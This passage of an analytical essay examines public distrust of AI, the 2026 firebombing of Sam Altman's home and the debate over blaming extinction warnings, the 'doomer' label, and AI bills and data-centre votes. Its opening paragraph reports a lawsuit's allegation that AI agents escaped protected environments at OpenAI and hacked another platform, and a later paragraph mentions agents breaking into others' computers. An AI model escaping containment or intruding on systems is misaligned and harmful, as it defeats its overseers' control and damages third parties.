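The most alarming allegations about AI companies' conduct came too late to explain the NBC poll. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is a lawsuit on behalf of four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also cites reports that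 companies later investigated thousands of similar events, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

If Slovic's asymmetry principle applies to AI companies as it does to distrusted industries, such news will hurt them more than good news can help. A pollster could check this by repeating the NBC question and comparing the answers from before and after July. Trust was already low in the spring, so these incidents can't be the original cause of the distrust.

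AI became much more common in everyday life between 2024 and 2025, but the Annenberg researchers found no significant improvement in how people saw AI scientists, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to produce trust. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues found that people who felt more able to use and understand AI saw slightly less risk in it and somewhat more benefit. Experience may reassure people, or people who already like AI may spend more time learning about it.

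Trust also varies a lot between countries. Axios cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% of Americans. The technology is similar in both countries, so it can't explain the gap. American executives' warnings might explain some of it, but so might China's state-controlled press, its faster economic growth, or reluctance to criticise something the government supports.

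These polls can't separate the three explanations. Worry about jobs seems a more likely explanation than fear of extinction, since Hoes and Gilardi's participants were far more concerned about present problems and jobs ranked first in the message test. If so, executives' predictions about employment would have damaged their own industry more than anything MIRI has published.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

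At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he travelled to the city to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

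The man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint described in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Investigators say he was carrying a document that discussed killing Altman and listed the names and addresses of people who ran or invested in AI companies. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes online messages in which he called AI's course "a race to the grave". In one from December 2025, quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

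The defendant's lawyer gave a different explanation in July, saying he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police had also considered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

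Both explanations could be true. Fear of extinction might explain the choice of target, and illness might explain why one person allegedly attacked it when many others who share the fear have not. A single case can't show whether the warnings made violence more likely, because someone in a psychotic crisis might have attacked someone else for another reason even without the warnings.

Not all the violence that month was about extinction. Three days before the attack, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property, though Fortune (2026) reported it was unclear whether they had been aiming at him.

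### Who got the blame

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he criticised two extremes. One group, he said, promised that everyone would soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home, while "the doomers" had "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

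*Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, on the suspect's "long radicalization process". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the book's argument doesn't lead to that conclusion, because it predicts disaster if *anyone* builds a superintelligence. Killing one chief executive would leave every other company free to build one, which is why MIRI's staff want a treaty.

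A title can still affect someone who doesn't follow the argument. Wright accepts that speech can make violence more likely without making the speaker morally responsible for it. But he sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than the perception that rich people are blocking regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given $50 million to a political fund that fights AI rules and the candidates who support them. Wright, too, is guessing about the suspect's motives, as he more or less admits.

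Sam Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* and Gizmodo replied that AI executives had spread the frightening claims in the first place. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the claims are harmless.

Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human values, publicly disagreed with Lehane. Wolfe thought it was bad to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. He softened this after reading Lehane's full remarks, saying that Lehane had accepted that people had legitimate questions.

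The suspect had posted on a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says he posted 34 messages in about two years, had no role in the group and received a warning for one ambiguous message. Another group, Stop AI, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

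PauseAI argues that without peaceful campaigns there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That is plausible, and two groups did limit what the accused could say to them. But if the charges are true, those limits evidently didn't calm him down. Nobody knows how many other people such groups have persuaded to write to their representatives instead.

### "Doomer" and "radiophobe"

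The University of Edinburgh describes AI doomers as people who worry that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and "AI boomers" as techno-optimists who want its benefits sooner. By that definition Altman could be called a doomer, since OpenAI's leaders signed the 2023 statement about extinction. The word also covers both a researcher who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 99.9%, though they would probably want very different policies.

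The label "doomer" has some of the same effects as "radiophobia". Once a company calls a critic a doomer, people can dismiss the critic's argument without answering it. Wolfe's complaint to his own employer resembles the one that evacuees from Pripyat made about "radiophobia", their "terrible word".

People usually apply "radiophobia" to those who have heard a warning, such as a mother avoiding milk, but "doomer" is often aimed at those who give one. An exposed villager labelled radiophobic might also lose a pension or medical care. The targets of "doomer" include professors and successful authors, who can defend themselves in print. "Doomer" is also a milder word. Even Wright, who defends Yudkowsky against the charge of causing the attack, jokingly calls him "Doomer-in-chief".

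The more important difference is that AI has no dose to measure. Critics can say that an argument that AI could cause extinction has a weak step, and several have, but they can't show that a person who finds it convincing is overestimating a known risk. So far the label describes a disagreement about the future. If people start using the attack to suggest that everyone who worries about extinction is unstable, the label will become much more like "radiophobia".

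### Bills in Congress and votes on data centres

In Slovic's surveys, people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded most. There is less evidence for AI, and people's support for action doesn't always follow their estimates of risk. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but only 57% put that risk at 40% or more. At least 36% wanted to make it a priority while putting the risk below 40%, which is reasonable given how serious extinction would be. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

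People who agree that something should be a priority may not support a particular law. People can also want rules without being very frightened. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites a 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss in which Americans generally expected more good than harm from AI, yet a substantial share supported regulation. Wide support may not achieve much when few people feel strongly. In the five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares so little about an issue, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens.

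By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly AI's abilities grow. This comes closest to what people worried about superintelligence have asked for.

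There is no causal evidence that extinction warnings produced these bills. The warnings may have given legislators the idea that a model could be too dangerous to release. But the bills also followed a year of reported incidents in which AI agents broke into other people's computers. Those incidents could have led politicians to want a regulator even if they had never heard of MIRI.

The AI industry's clearest defeat in 2026 came in local votes on data centres. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters sided against the developers in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and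 air pollution, objections people might make to any large factory.

Some of those voters may also have feared or disliked AI, which could have made them less willing to accept a noisy data center, but the results can't show how many. It would be a mistake to attribute the votes to extinction warnings, just as it is a mistake to blame fear for every cancelled American reactor.
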